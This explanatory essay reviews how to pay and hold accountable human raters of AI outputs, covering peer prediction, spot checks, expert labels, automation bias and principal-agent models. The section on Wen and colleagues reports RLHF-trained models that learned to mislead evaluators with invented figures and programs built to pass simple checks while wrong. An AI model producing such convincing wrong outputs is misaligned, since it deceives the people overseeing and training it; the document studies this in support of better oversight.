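Suppose a rater has looked up the Suez Canal's opening date and knows that the more elegant of two answers is wrong, but expects 60% of other raters to choose it. If she is paid $1 for matching one of them at random, she earns an average of 60 cents by choosing the wrong answer and 40 cents by choosing the right one. Paying her for matching the majority instead makes honesty even less rewarding, because a majority of 11 other raters will choose the wrong answer about 75% of the time.

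The same thing can happen without an attractive mistake. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a reviewer who expects her peers to mark nearly every conference paper "acceptable". If she is paid only for agreement, she may mark a weak paper "acceptable" too. An employer looking for rare harmful answers would have the same problem if its raters expected everyone else to say "harmless".

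The majority view also depends on which raters are included. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removing inconsistent raters reversed some majority verdicts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

### How peer prediction works

Peer prediction tries to reward raters for the information in their answers, not just for agreeing with each other. The early version by Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) required the employer to know in advance how raters' judgments were related. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) removed this requirement by using many similar questions. A rater gains when she agrees with another rater about the same item, and loses when her answer to one item matches the other rater's answer to a different item. The comparison across different items estimates how often the two would agree by habit or chance.

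Suppose Maya and Tom each compare many pairs of AI answers, and the better answer comes first half the time. When they judge carefully, each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They then agree on the same pair 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, and their answers to different pairs match 50% of the time. Each earns the difference, 0.18 points.

| What both raters do | Match on the same pair | Match on different pairs | Score |
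|---|---|---|---|
| Judge carefully | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Pick at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Always choose the first answer | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Always choose the longer answer | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

Paying Maya and Tom simply for agreeing would reward them most for always choosing the first answer. Peer prediction pays them nothing for that, because it subtracts how often their choices match on different pairs, and those would always match too. If Tom is careful, Maya does best by being careful too, since choices unrelated to quality score zero on average.

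The last row shows what can still go wrong. Here length has nothing to do with quality, and the longer answer comes first half the time. Two raters who both choose the longer answer always agree without seeming to agree by habit, and they earn almost three times as much as careful raters. If Tom is already doing this, Maya would score zero by judging carefully. Once both choose by length, neither can gain by switching alone, so they may continue even if they would rather do honest work.

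Gao and colleagues prove that this weakness exists in every scheme that uses only raters' reports and doesn't require the employer to know beforehand how those reports are related. No such scheme can guarantee that a group will be rewarded most for careful, honest work, because it can't distinguish agreement about quality from agreement about something easier to see. In peer grading, for example, students can see an essay's length, formatting and grammatical mistakes at a glance. The 2020 paper adds that even a large class that can't settle on one such feature might reach similar grades by combining several.

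Raters may not answer truthfully in practice. Gao and colleagues describe the experimental evidence as mixed, with participants answering truthfully in some studies and colluding on uninformative answers in another.

### Can a few spot checks fix it?

An employer could combine the two methods by comparing some ratings with those of a trusted expert and using peer prediction for the rest. Gao and colleagues compare this with a simpler scheme that uses the same kind of spot checks but pays a flat amount for every unchecked item. The simpler scheme needs no more checks than any of the peer-prediction schemes they examine, and it gives a stronger guarantee because careful work is each rater's best choice whatever the others do.

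Maya and Tom's numbers show why. Suppose care costs a rater $1 an item. A checked item pays $20 if it matches the expert, who is always right, and unchecked items pay a flat rate. A careful rater matches the expert 80% of the time and one who goes by length matches 50%, so care earns an average of $6 more on each checked item. Care is therefore worthwhile if the employer checks more than one item in six.

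Now suppose unchecked items pay $10 per point of peer-prediction score. Raters who all go by length earn $5 on each of these items, while raters who are all careful earn $1.80. The employer would have to check 46% of items before the group earned more by being careful, and 55% before a single careful rater earned more than the others in a group that goes by length. Peer prediction was supposed to reduce the need for checks, but here it pays raters to go by length, which the checks are meant to discourage.

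This argument assumes that the other raters will not be careful. If Maya expects Tom to be careful, peer prediction gives her $1.80 for work that costs $1, with no checks at all. Gao and colleagues also count only the number of checks and ignore the size of the rewards. That suits a class where the reward is a grade, but an employer that pays money may prefer small, frequent payments to rare $100 rewards. Wright and others did, however, use the simpler scheme in a large class over three years and reported that it worked well.

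*Spot Check Equivalence* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares the two methods by calculating how much spot checking would be as effective as a given peer-prediction scheme, and tests this measure in simulations. If an employer knew that a scheme was as effective as checking 3% of items, it could compare the scheme's cost with what an expert would charge to check them. The comparison only makes sense where an expert can say what the right answer is, so it doesn't help with tasks like rating birthday poems.

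### Peer prediction for AI feedback

Raters who copy their choices from the same chatbot will match closely, and ordinary peer prediction will reward them for it.

In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025), the employer asks a chatbot the same questions, then compares raters only across questions that the chatbot answered the same way. If Maya and Tom both copy the chatbot, their answers match as often on different pairs as on the same pair, so they score zero. If they work carefully, they still earn points for agreeing about what the chatbot missed. When the chatbot is right 80% of the time and its mistakes are independent of theirs, careful work earns each of them about 0.12 points instead of 0.18. When it is right 95% of the time, they earn only 0.03, so the employer would have to pay much more per point to keep them working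 carefully.

Zhang and colleagues tested their assumptions on two datasets of subjective labels, using five common language models. After they allowed for the employer's chatbot, people's answers were more strongly related to one another than the chatbots' answers were, provided that the raters and the employer used the same model. The method can therefore catch raters who copy a chatbot or guess on some items. It can't reliably catch raters who do the work and then use the chatbot's answers to decide what to report. They write that catching these raters may require a lot of checking against the truth.

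Preference comparisons are also difficult because most peer-prediction schemes treat questions as interchangeable, but comparisons of the same few answers are related. If A beats B and B beats C, A will probably beat C. *Carrot and Stick* (2024) uses this pattern to score raters. When Maya says that A is better than B, other people are more likely to prefer a third answer, C, over B than over A. She gains if one rater prefers C to B and loses if another prefers C to A.

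Chen and colleagues also pay raters for plain agreement, but on rankings. If Maya ranks three answers A, B, C and Tom ranks them A, C, B, they agree on two of the three possible pairs, and the employer pays them for those two. Chen and colleagues prove that honest ranking is each rater's best choice as long as the others are honest. The proof requires that raters have no reason to expect one answer to be the favourite before they read them, and that their rankings tend towards the true order, with independent errors. Maya can then expect others to be more likely to agree with her than disagree, whatever order she sees. Honesty also gives her the best chance of reaching any given level of pay, so the result holds even if she dislikes risk.

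The canal question doesn't meet these conditions. A rater who knows that the elegant answer has the wrong date expects other people to miss the error and disagree with her. The scheme is better suited to mistakes that differ from rater to rater. Chen and colleagues tested it on simulated rankings and on people's rankings of sushi, but not on paid raters of AI outputs.

Some researchers apply peer prediction to the AI models themselves. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), one model's answer earns points according to how much it helps a second model predict a third model's answer. The idea is that honest, informative answers are better clues to what other models will say. This method could reduce the need for human ratings, but it doesn't show how to pay the people who still provide them.

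### Asking raters to predict other people

The best evidence that thinking about other people's answers can help comes from two experiments in which the researchers could check answers against the truth. Gao and colleagues cite one by Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011), who tried a range of social and financial incentives on inexpert online workers analysing the content of a source. Workers were more accurate when they had to think about how their peers would respond and their pay depended on it. The result depended on combining the two, so an employer shouldn't expect the same benefit from just asking raters to imagine their colleagues' views.

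The other is the reciprocal scoring experiment by Karger and colleagues, who asked 1,284 people ten questions about events later that month, such as Covid-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. In one group, $100 prizes went to the people whose answers were closest to the truth. In a second, the same prizes went to those who came closest to the forecasts of a panel of "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records. A control group knew that its prizes would go to people drawn at random.

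| Group | Typical error of main forecast | Typical error across the full range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Scored on the truth | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Scored on the expert panel | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Not scored | −0.34 | −0.32 |

The figures are medians, in standard deviations from the control group's mean, and lower is better. The group scored against the panel did slightly worse than the group scored against the truth only across the full range of forecasts, which also reflects how uncertain people were.

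Reciprocal scoring has the same weakness as peer prediction, since people could all settle on a lazy answer. In an example by Karger and colleagues, three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and they win a prize only if they agree. They could all say zero, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious work. If two of them know that the third always does the serious work, and expect to reach the same number by doing it themselves, their best choice is to do it too. In the experiment, the superforecasters' reputation creates this expectation.

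Karger and colleagues also worry that people will ignore facts they think the panel has missed, or coordinate their answers with a friend on the panel. They suggest large teams, anonymity, and outside judges who grade the forecasters' reasons. Grading reasons would add process accountability to a scheme based on agreement. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose extending reciprocal scoring to distant scenarios and to judging how insightful an explanation is.

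An AI developer could ask raters to predict what a panel of specialists would conclude after a full day of checking, and then convene the panel for a random sample of items. A rater who knows the canal's opening date would choose the right answer, because she would expect the specialists to find the date too. But if she expected the specialists to make a mistake, she would score better by predicting their mistake than by giving the right answer.

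### Expert labels in place of the truth

Both a specialist panel and a spot check treat an expert's opinion as the right answer. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers that found most didn't report how often their raters agreed. An employer that checks raters against an expert needs to know how often its experts agree with each other.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether labels were reliable on a task where no correct answers were available, judging proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers scored proposals written by an AI model, with four researchers on each set. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The study compared the resulting labels with the scores of the other two researchers on that set, who had not taken part in the discussion.

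At first, the researchers agreed only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Discussion alone didn't raise overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards, but agreement reached 68% on judgments in which the researcher reported strong confidence. The final benchmark also required a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale. It contains 92 pairs of proposals, and Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would match its labels 77% of the time. The usual measure of agreement gives 83% but covers only 50 of the pairs.

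These percentages affect how much an employer would have to pay. Suppose a careful rater matches the labels as often as another expert does, and a guesser matches them half the time. Suppose also that being careful costs $1 an item and the employer checks 5% of items.

| Labels the employer uses | Experts' agreement | Smallest reward that makes care worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| All first judgments | 53% | $667 |
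| Confident judgments after discussion | 68% | $111 |
| The final benchmark | 77% | $74 |

Better labels make it cheaper to pay raters for accuracy, but they cover fewer comparisons. After discussion, only 65 of the 353 comparisons involved strong confidence, so the employer would be scoring raters mainly on the clearer cases. An AI model can't yet replace the experts on this task, since the best one Baig and colleagues tested matched the labels 60% of the time.

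Even 77% agreement shows only how often experts think alike, since nobody carried out the proposed research to see which proposal was better. The recorded discussions suggest that some disagreements were mistakes. One researcher had misread the proposal in 17% of cases and didn't know about relevant earlier work in 9%. Another 23% came from different expectations about how AI systems or research methods would behave, which later experiments might settle. In 21%, the researchers weighed a proposal's importance, novelty and practicality differently, so a rater could match the expert only by adopting the expert's priorities.

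## Can accountability help raters who cannot tell which answer is right?

The experts who judged proposals for AI safety research sometimes disagreed because one had misread a proposal, and sometimes because one didn't know about relevant earlier work. AI raters make both kinds of mistake. A reward or a strict reviewer can motivate a rater to read more carefully, which would fix a misreading, but neither gives her knowledge she lacks. At most, they prompt her to look something up, which helps only if she has a source she can understand and the time to read it.

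Suppose every task offers two answers, and a rater can work out which is right on a share k of the tasks if she tries. She tries on a share e of them and guesses whenever she doesn't try or can't work it out. Her accuracy is then

½ + ek/2.

As in the example of late verification, the last column assumes that trying costs her $1 an item and that her employer verifies 5% of items.

| Tasks she could solve | Accuracy if she tries half the time | Accuracy if she always tries | Smallest reward that makes trying worthwhile |
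|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 72.5% | 95% | $44 |
| 50% | 62.5% | 75% | $80 |
| 20% | 55% | 60% | $200 |
| None | 50% | 50% | No reward is enough |

An employer whose raters can't tell which answer is right therefore pays more for the same effort and gets less accuracy from it. The formula also overstates these raters' accuracy, because it assumes that they guess at random when they don't know the answer. They can do worse than chance if the wrong answer is more convincing.

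### When does payment change performance?

Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, reviewed 74 experiments that paid people nothing, a little or a lot for good performance. Most often, payment had no effect on average performance, though higher pay usually made performance less variable. Pay often helped on judgment tasks where more effort gives better results. Camerer and Hogarth compare effort to labour and knowledge to capital, since pay can increase effort immediately, but extra effort achieves little without the knowledge a task requires.

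Mason and Watts (2009) ran two experiments on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay. Higher pay led people to do more work but not better work. People who earned more also thought their work was worth more, so they were no more motivated than people who earned less. Paying by quota produced better work for less money than paying by the piece.

Paying more for a task is different from paying for correct answers. Ho, Slivkins and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, tested bonuses for high-quality work on the same platform. They found that the bonuses raised quality on tasks where workers could do better by trying harder, which fits the pattern in the older review.

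### Wrong answers that became more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest evidence that paid, hard-working judges can fail. The researchers trained two small language models with standard RLHF methods and had people judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which were which.

One task was answering questions about long passages. The 35 evaluators were native English speakers hired through the freelance site Upwork, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students. They saw the passage, two possible answers, and a model's choice with its argument. They had three minutes, which was too short to read the passages properly, since these averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). They earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. The other task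 was judging whether a computer program was correct. Ten students with experience of the programming language had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own test cases.

| Task, and what the training rewarded | Verdicts that were wrong, before and after | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, rewarded for persuading judges of such answers | 43%, 59% | 41%, 65% |
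| Questions, rewarded for general user preferences | 41%, 48% | 47%, 70% |
| Programs, rewarded for passing two simple tests | 31%, 46% | 30%, 48% |

Training barely made the outputs more correct, but it raised the rate at which people approved them by 6 to 14 percentage points. Although evaluators had a financial reason to be accurate, those in the first row ended up wrong more often than if they had flipped a coin. At that error rate they earned an average of about $2.12 a verdict, compared with $2.25 for flipping a coin.

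Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain the rise in errors. On the programming task, evaluators spent slightly more time on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, yet made more mistakes. On the reading task, they used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, but this is weaker evidence because they couldn't have taken longer.

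Those extra tests are also a problem for process accountability, because a reviewer who graded evaluators on how many tests they wrote would have given them higher marks as their accuracy fell. Written reasons could also mislead a reviewer. One evaluator accepted an answer that the model had supported with invented figures, and explained that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". This explanation looks like evidence of careful work, as did the persuasive comments in the forecasting tournament.

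The programming result also depends on how Wen and colleagues designed the reward. In a pilot, they noticed that people usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests. After training, wrong programs could pass all the tests an evaluator wrote, while wrong programs from the untrained model typically failed the first one. This reward leads to deception more directly than ordinary preference data does, but it shows what can happen when raters all check answers in the same way. If an employer makes every rater follow one short checklist and trains a model on the results, the training will favour answers that pass the checklist, even if they are wrong.

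When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the models improved, and their remaining mistakes fooled people far less often. An employer can reward correctness only where it already knows the right answers.

A smaller problem is that employers can't count on raters to respond to a pay formula as theory predicts. The programming evaluators earned $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence, $4 for a correct one given with 75% confidence and $2 for saying they were unsure. A wrong verdict still earned $1 with full confidence and $2 with 75%. Even someone evenly torn between the two verdicts would have averaged $5 by claiming full confidence and $3 by claiming 75%, so claiming full confidence always paid best on average. Yet the trained model's wrong programs mainly increased the number of mistaken approvals at 75%. Either these evaluators disliked the risk or they didn't work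 out what the pay scheme rewarded.

### Hearing the other side

If judges lack knowledge, an employer can change the information they see instead of their pay. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* with judges who had to answer questions about a science fiction story they hadn't read. In a debate, two people who had the story argued for different answers and could reveal short quotations from it. In the comparison, called consultancy, the judge heard from only one such person, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

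The judges were wrong in 16% of debates and 26% of consultancies, although the debates were about a third shorter. They could continue for as many rounds as they liked, at a small cost to their score. The score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability the judge finally put on the right answer and t is the number of extra rounds. This is a proper scoring rule. An extra round cost about as much as a judge would gain by moving from 80% to 83% on the right answer. Judges saw their average scores on a leaderboard and learned the right answer after each session, but they earned the same hourly wage whatever they scored.

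The same scoring applied in debates and consultancies, so stronger incentives can't explain the difference. It most likely arose because the second debater could point out what the first had left out. In consultancies, 52% of errors happened because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence, and a bonus for the judge would not have uncovered it. More care would have prevented some mistakes, however. In a third of the debates they got wrong, judges had stopped after a single round or right after changing their minds, before anyone could answer their latest reasoning.

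The experiment was small and not fully controlled. Its 19 participants, who took turns as debaters and judges, included 12 members of a university debating team and six of the researchers. The researchers added the consultancies several months after the debates began. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, debate was no better than consultancy. GPT-4 was far weaker than current models, so we can infer little from this result about how debates between today's models would turn out.

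Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, also had language models defend opposing answers, and reached the conclusion in their title. Wen and colleagues may have found that more convincing answers misled people because their evaluators saw a single argument, while in a debate a persuasive opponent can attack the wrong answer. Time limits could also matter, since Khan's team, according to Wen and colleagues, set none and told evaluators to do their best.

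### A bonus that made no difference

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), a larger experiment, did vary how people were rewarded. The researchers hired 2,784 online workers to check emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly copied from tables in company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves, using the kinds of mistake that language models make on this task, so they knew which were wrong. Every screen showed the rules for a correct figure at the bottom. Each worker earned £1.95 for checking ten tables, and a random half could also win £0.75 by being among the most accurate 10%.

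Workers were right about two-thirds of the time, and the bonus made no meaningful difference to their accuracy. Beck and colleagues suggest that people may already have been doing their best, or that the bonus was too small or seemed out of reach. The pay figures fit the second explanation at least as well as the first. Workers spent about nine minutes on the tables and earned roughly 21 pence a minute. At that rate, an extra minute of checking was worth it only if it raised a worker's chance of winning the bonus by at least 28 percentage points.

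The pattern of mistakes is more informative, because some errors were much harder to catch than others. The last column below shows how often at least three of five workers would catch each error if they worked independently and were equally good at catching it.

| Error in the suggestion | Caught by one worker | Caught by a majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| A mistyped or invented number | 82% | 96% |
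| The right number for the wrong year or category | 77% | 92% |
| A number that broke the definitions | 31% | 18% |

Most workers could compare two numbers but couldn't apply a definition, even with the definition on the screen. If they had been generally careless, they would have missed all three items at similar rates. One suggestion was correct, but only 21% of workers accepted it. Seeing why it was correct required knowing about two ways of counting emissions from electricity. Hiring more raters makes this worse, because the majority outvotes the few who understand the rule.

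Beck and colleagues also required half of the workers to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. These workers rejected fewer of the AI's figures, both wrong and right, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. The requirement resembles asking raters for reasons only when they disagree with an AI system or a colleague, which makes agreeing easier. An employer could avoid that by asking for the same evidence whether a rater agrees or disagrees.

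These results don't settle whether process or outcome accountability suits raters who cannot tell which answer is right. Beck and colleagues compared a weak form of outcome accountability with flat pay, but nobody had to defend a method. Wen and colleagues used a single pay scheme for each task, and Michael and colleagues scored every judge by the same rule. Both studies show that people who are paid or scored for accuracy can still be wrong very often, but not how much worse the same people would have done without that incentive, or whether having to explain themselves would have helped.

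An employer could test whether its raters lack effort or means, and do so more cheaply than the researchers did. It could give the raters items with known answers, offer a random half of them a substantial bonus for accuracy, and give an independently chosen random half more time and better sources. The raters had been holding back if only the bonus improves accuracy, but they had been trying and lacked the means if only the extra time and sources do.

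### Following an automated aid

A rater who sees an AI model's suggested verdict before giving her own can also fail by not checking a suggestion she could have checked. Psychologists studied this problem in aviation long before chatbots. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes 80 students who kept a marker on a moving target during simulated flights while watching gauges and a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

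Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six events it failed to signal, while students without it missed 0.2. On six other events, the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments, and students followed it an average of 3.9 times. The aid still helped overall, raising the number of correct responses from 84 to 89 out of 100. The students underestimated its accuracy, guessing that about 82% of its recommendations were right when the true figure was 94%.

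These students had the right answer in front of them but didn't look, so accountability could help. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested this in the same kind of simulation. Students held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions, a form of outcome accountability, missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong recommendations.

In *Automation Bias*, by contrast, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing airline-style accountability on professional pilots in simulated flights had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation did check it more and make fewer errors. This is only a correlation, and conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more. Pilots already answer for their decisions at work, so an experimenter's instruction may have added little. The same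 could be true of experienced raters who already expect reviews.

There is little other evidence. In Shah and Bliss's *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* (2017), 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students made more errors with the worse aid, but not if they were held accountable. With so few participants, the lack of a difference among accountable students could easily be due to chance. When Wilkins searched for published work on accountability and automation for *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (2019), he found only this experiment and the one by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick. He noted that in both, a researcher acting as an authority figure was present, which few online raters would experience.

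Wilkins tried to leave out the authority figure. Half of his 40 participants expected an interview after a simulation in which they could share resources with an automated partner, and the other half were told that nobody was collecting data. The two groups shared different amounts and got different scores. But believing that nobody is recording anything could change people's behaviour by itself, so expecting an interview may not have caused these differences.

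Telling people about an automated system's mistakes may do more to make them check its output than reminding them of their responsibility. In an experiment where people chose job applicants with the help of an automated system, those who were told about the system's errors checked its information more thoroughly, while those who were told they were responsible for the decision did not. An AI developer could give its raters recent examples of wrong suggestions from the model they work with, including well-written ones.

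How much accountability helps will depend on what raters can check a suggestion against. If a rater reads in an AI model's answer that the Suez Canal opened in 1859, she can look it up in a reference book, and a reward for accuracy gives her a reason to do so. The students in Skitka's study could check suggestions against instruments that were always right, but a rater with three minutes, a long passage and a model's selective quotations from it has nothing that reliable.

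## How should pay combine accuracy and method?

The forecasting tournament's hybrid scheme split points equally between accuracy and method, but the experiment did not test whether that split was best. The best split depends on how much luck affects each score and how easily a rater can raise either score without doing better work. Economists have studied both factors with principal-agent models.

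### When is a second score worth using?

In *Moral hazard and observability*, Holmstrom (1979) proved the informativeness principle, which holds that adding a measure to a contract can make both employer and worker better off if and only if the measure adds information about the worker's effort. The measure can be very noisy, so even casual supervision can be useful.

Some measures reflect a rater's effort directly, such as a log of whether she opened a source. Others help separate her effort from luck. Suppose she gets 70% of her verified items right. If other raters got 55% on the same items, the items were hard and she probably worked carefully, but if the others got 90%, she probably didn't. Similarly, finding a misprint in her reference book shows that her wrong date for the Suez Canal was not a sign of carelessness.

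Other measures add nothing, such as the size of a loss when a person can only affect how likely it is. In his Nobel Prize lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) gives the example of insurance against break-ins. If precautions make a break-in less likely but don't affect the damage it causes, the insurer should charge the same deductible every time and pay for all the remaining damage. Similarly, if a rater can't tell which of her mistakes will do the most harm, her employer should deduct the same amount for each.

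A second measure helps because it reduces the role of luck in a worker's pay. Harris and Raviv (1979) found that monitoring brings no gain if the worker doesn't mind risk, since the employer can then pay for results alone. But a contractor who needs her bonus to pay the rent does mind risk. Holmstrom's result also assumes that the measure is free, whereas in practice a review can be informative and still cost more than it is worth.

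### How much should each score count?

Suppose an employer verifies 25 of a rater's items a month and reviews 100 of her written rationales on other items. Her outcome score is the percentage of verified items she got right, and her process score is the percentage of rationales that passed. More careful work raises both scores by the same amount.

If she succeeds 80% of the time on each, a single item, scored 0 or 100, has a standard deviation of 40 points. The average of 25 items has a standard deviation of 40/√25 = 8 points, and the average of 100 has one of 4. The variances, which are the squares of these figures, are 64 and 16. If the process score has weight w, the outcome score has weight 1 − w and their errors are independent, the variance of the combined score is

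16w² + 64(1 − w)².

This is smallest where its slope, 32w − 128(1 − w), is zero, which gives w = 0.8. In general, the best weights are inversely proportional to the variances. Here the process score has a quarter of the outcome score's variance, so it gets four times the weight.

The best mix of the accuracy and process scores has a standard deviation of 3.6 points, compared with 4 for the process score alone. An employer that weighted the two equally would get a standard deviation of 4.5, so its score would be noisier than if it had ignored the verified items.

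If care affects one score more than the other, each score's weight should be proportional to the effect of care on that score divided by the score's variance. For example, if the outcome score had four times the variance of the process score and care raised it twice as much, the process score would get only twice the weight of the outcome score.

The process score should also get less weight if one person reviews all the rationales. Suppose reviewers' harshness varies with a standard deviation of 8 points. Having the same person read more rationales doesn't average out their harshness, so the variance of the process score rises from 16 to 80 and its best weight falls to 44%. If four reviewers each read a quarter of the rationales, the variance is 32 and the best weight is 67%.

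### When raters polish their reasons

A rater may also be able to raise her process score by making her reasons sound better. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied workers who divide their effort among several tasks. When the tasks compete for a worker's time, rewarding one draws effort away from the others.

Suppose an hour of checking facts raises both of a rater's scores by 4 points each, while an hour of polishing her reasons raises only the process score, by 6 points. Checking then adds 4 points to her combined score whatever the weights, and polishing adds 6w, where w is the weight on the process score.

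| Weight on process score | Standard deviation of combined score | Points from an hour of checking | Points from an hour of polishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.0 | 4 | 6.0 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4 | 4.8 |
| 60% | 4.0 | 4 | 3.6 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 4 | 3.0 |
| 0% | 8.0 | 4 | 0 |

The weight of 80% was best when she couldn't polish, but now it pays her to polish instead of checking. Checking pays better at any weight below 67%. At 60%, the combined score is as precise as the process score alone, and she has no reason to polish. (If each activity became less productive the longer she did it, she would do some of both, and a lower weight would shift her time towards checking.)

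A chatbot makes polishing much quicker. If an hour of polishing with one added 20 points, the employer would have to keep the weight on the process score below 20%. The standard deviation would then be at least 6.4 points, so reviewing 100 rationales would reduce the role of luck much less.

An employer with no verified items can't shift weight to them, but it can make the whole bonus smaller. Suppose checking and polishing raise the process score equally and are equally tiring, but only checking is useful. Let α be the share of the value of a point that the rater receives. If the burden of each activity is half the square of the effort she puts into it, she puts α into each. The total gain to her and her employer is then

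α − α²/2 − α²/2 = α − α²,

which is greatest when α is one half. The employer should therefore pay her only half of what a point would be worth if she earned it honestly, even if the score had no random error.

Holmström's lecture describes what can happen when a bonus is too strong. The US bank Wells Fargo measured its branch managers' sales daily, and some managers opened accounts without customers' knowledge. The accounts brought the bank about $2.6 million in profit and led to $185 million in penalties.

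Well-written reasons can be valuable in themselves because colleagues and reviewers use them. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, the best reward for writing depends on this value minus the value of the work that writing displaces. Suppose an hour of writing is worth $6 to the employer and an hour of checking is worth $20. If each extra hour of writing takes half an hour away from checking, the employer loses $4 overall and should pay nothing extra for writing, even if reviewers could measure its quality perfectly. If the extra hour took only six minutes from checking, the employer would gain $4, and some reward would make sense.

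The best scheme can even be a fixed wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom show this for a building contractor whose client can measure punctuality but not attention to detail. Any bonus for punctuality would lead him to neglect the details, without which the job is worthless. But their proof assumes that he does some work willingly without a bonus, which isn't true of a rater who picks answers at random when nobody is checking.

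Another remedy is to split the job. One group of raters could check facts and earn a bonus for accuracy, while another compared essays for a fixed wage. Nobody would then neglect essays to earn more from checking facts.

The same theory suggests that freelance work from home suits jobs whose results are easy to measure, because strong incentives keep a freelancer's attention on the task even though she is free to do other things. When performance is hard to measure, Holmstrom and Milgrom expect firms to hire employees, pay them a fixed wage and restrict their outside work. They cite research on electronics companies, where the best predictor of an in-house sales force was how hard it was to measure individual sales. By this reasoning, freelancers are an awkward choice for comparing poems or essays, although they may be cheaper and bring a wider range of tastes.

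### Controlling method, results or neither

Pay is only one way to control work. Ouchi (1979) argued in *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* that the right kind of control depends on whether the employer knows which methods lead to good results and whether it can measure those results. The last column of this table applies his scheme to AI rating.

| Knows the method? | Can measure results? | Ouchi's example | What to control | AI rating task |
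|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The Apollo moon programme | Whichever is cheaper | Checking a summary against its source |
| Yes | No | A tin can factory | Method | Applying a reliable safety rubric |
| No | Yes | A fashion boutique | Results | Predicting which answer users will choose |
| No | No | A research laboratory | Who joins, and their shared values | Choosing the better of two essays |

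In the tin can factory, a manager who sees that every step was done correctly knows that the cans are right without inspecting them. A safety rubric is rarely that reliable. It may, for example, penalise a useful warning about bleach. An employer with such a rubric knows less about good method than it thinks, so it needs some way to check results, such as having specialists judge a sample of answers without the rubric.

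For summaries, the employer can plant errors to test raters or review how they work. Planting errors will often be cheaper. But Ouchi would monitor every step of a moon landing because a single failure would do too much damage, and the same argument could justify reviewing how raters check summaries of medical records.

The value of a scientific discovery can take decades to recognise, and no rules can guarantee one. Ouchi therefore expects laboratories to rely on selecting people whose long training has taught them the profession's values. An AI developer could likewise hire experienced editors to compare essays for a fixed wage. It would spend more on recruitment and wages but less on supervision.

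Shared norms take time to learn, and Ouchi thinks they can't work with high turnover or a very mixed workforce. They would be hard to maintain on a project with more than ten thousand contractors. Written rules survive turnover much better. A developer that wants to learn about different tastes also has to be careful which norms it encourages. Its raters should share the norm of reading both essays properly, but they don't necessarily have to agree on which essay is better.

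Eisenhardt (1985), in *Control*, surveyed how 54 shops paid their sales staff. The study tested the theory that a shop that can specify the job in advance can reward staff for doing it as specified, while one that can't has more reason to pay for sales. How far a shop could specify the job was strongly related to how it paid. This suggests that employers match pay to the task, but it doesn't show that the shops that did so sold more.

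### Thresholds and feedback

Employers must also choose between a bonus for reaching a pass mark and pay that rises steadily with the score. Under either scheme, a rater may adjust her effort as she works. Holmström gives the example of a salesperson with a monthly target. Once she has met the target, or can no longer reach it, she has a reason to save the next sale for the following month.

A weekly accuracy target can leave a rater with no reason to be careful. If her bonus requires 18 right answers on 20 gold questions and she knows on Tuesday that she has missed three, she can no longer earn it, however careful she is for the rest of the week. If she earned $1 for each right answer instead, her next right answer would earn her the same amount whatever her score. Holmström and Milgrom proved in 1987 that, under certain assumptions about risk and effort, paying a constant rate like this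 is the best possible scheme when workers can watch their own progress.

A rater can adjust her effort in this way only if she knows her score. Hiding it until the end of the week would stop her, but it would also delay her learning. An employer that shows raters their mistakes immediately therefore has an extra reason to avoid pass marks.

Feedback and pay can also conflict when reviewers grade reasoning. To help a rater learn, a reviewer should tell her exactly what to improve. But the more she knows about what earns points, the easier it is to polish that part of her work. An employer could use some reviews only for teaching and others only for pay. There seems to be no research on whether this works for people who rate AI outputs.

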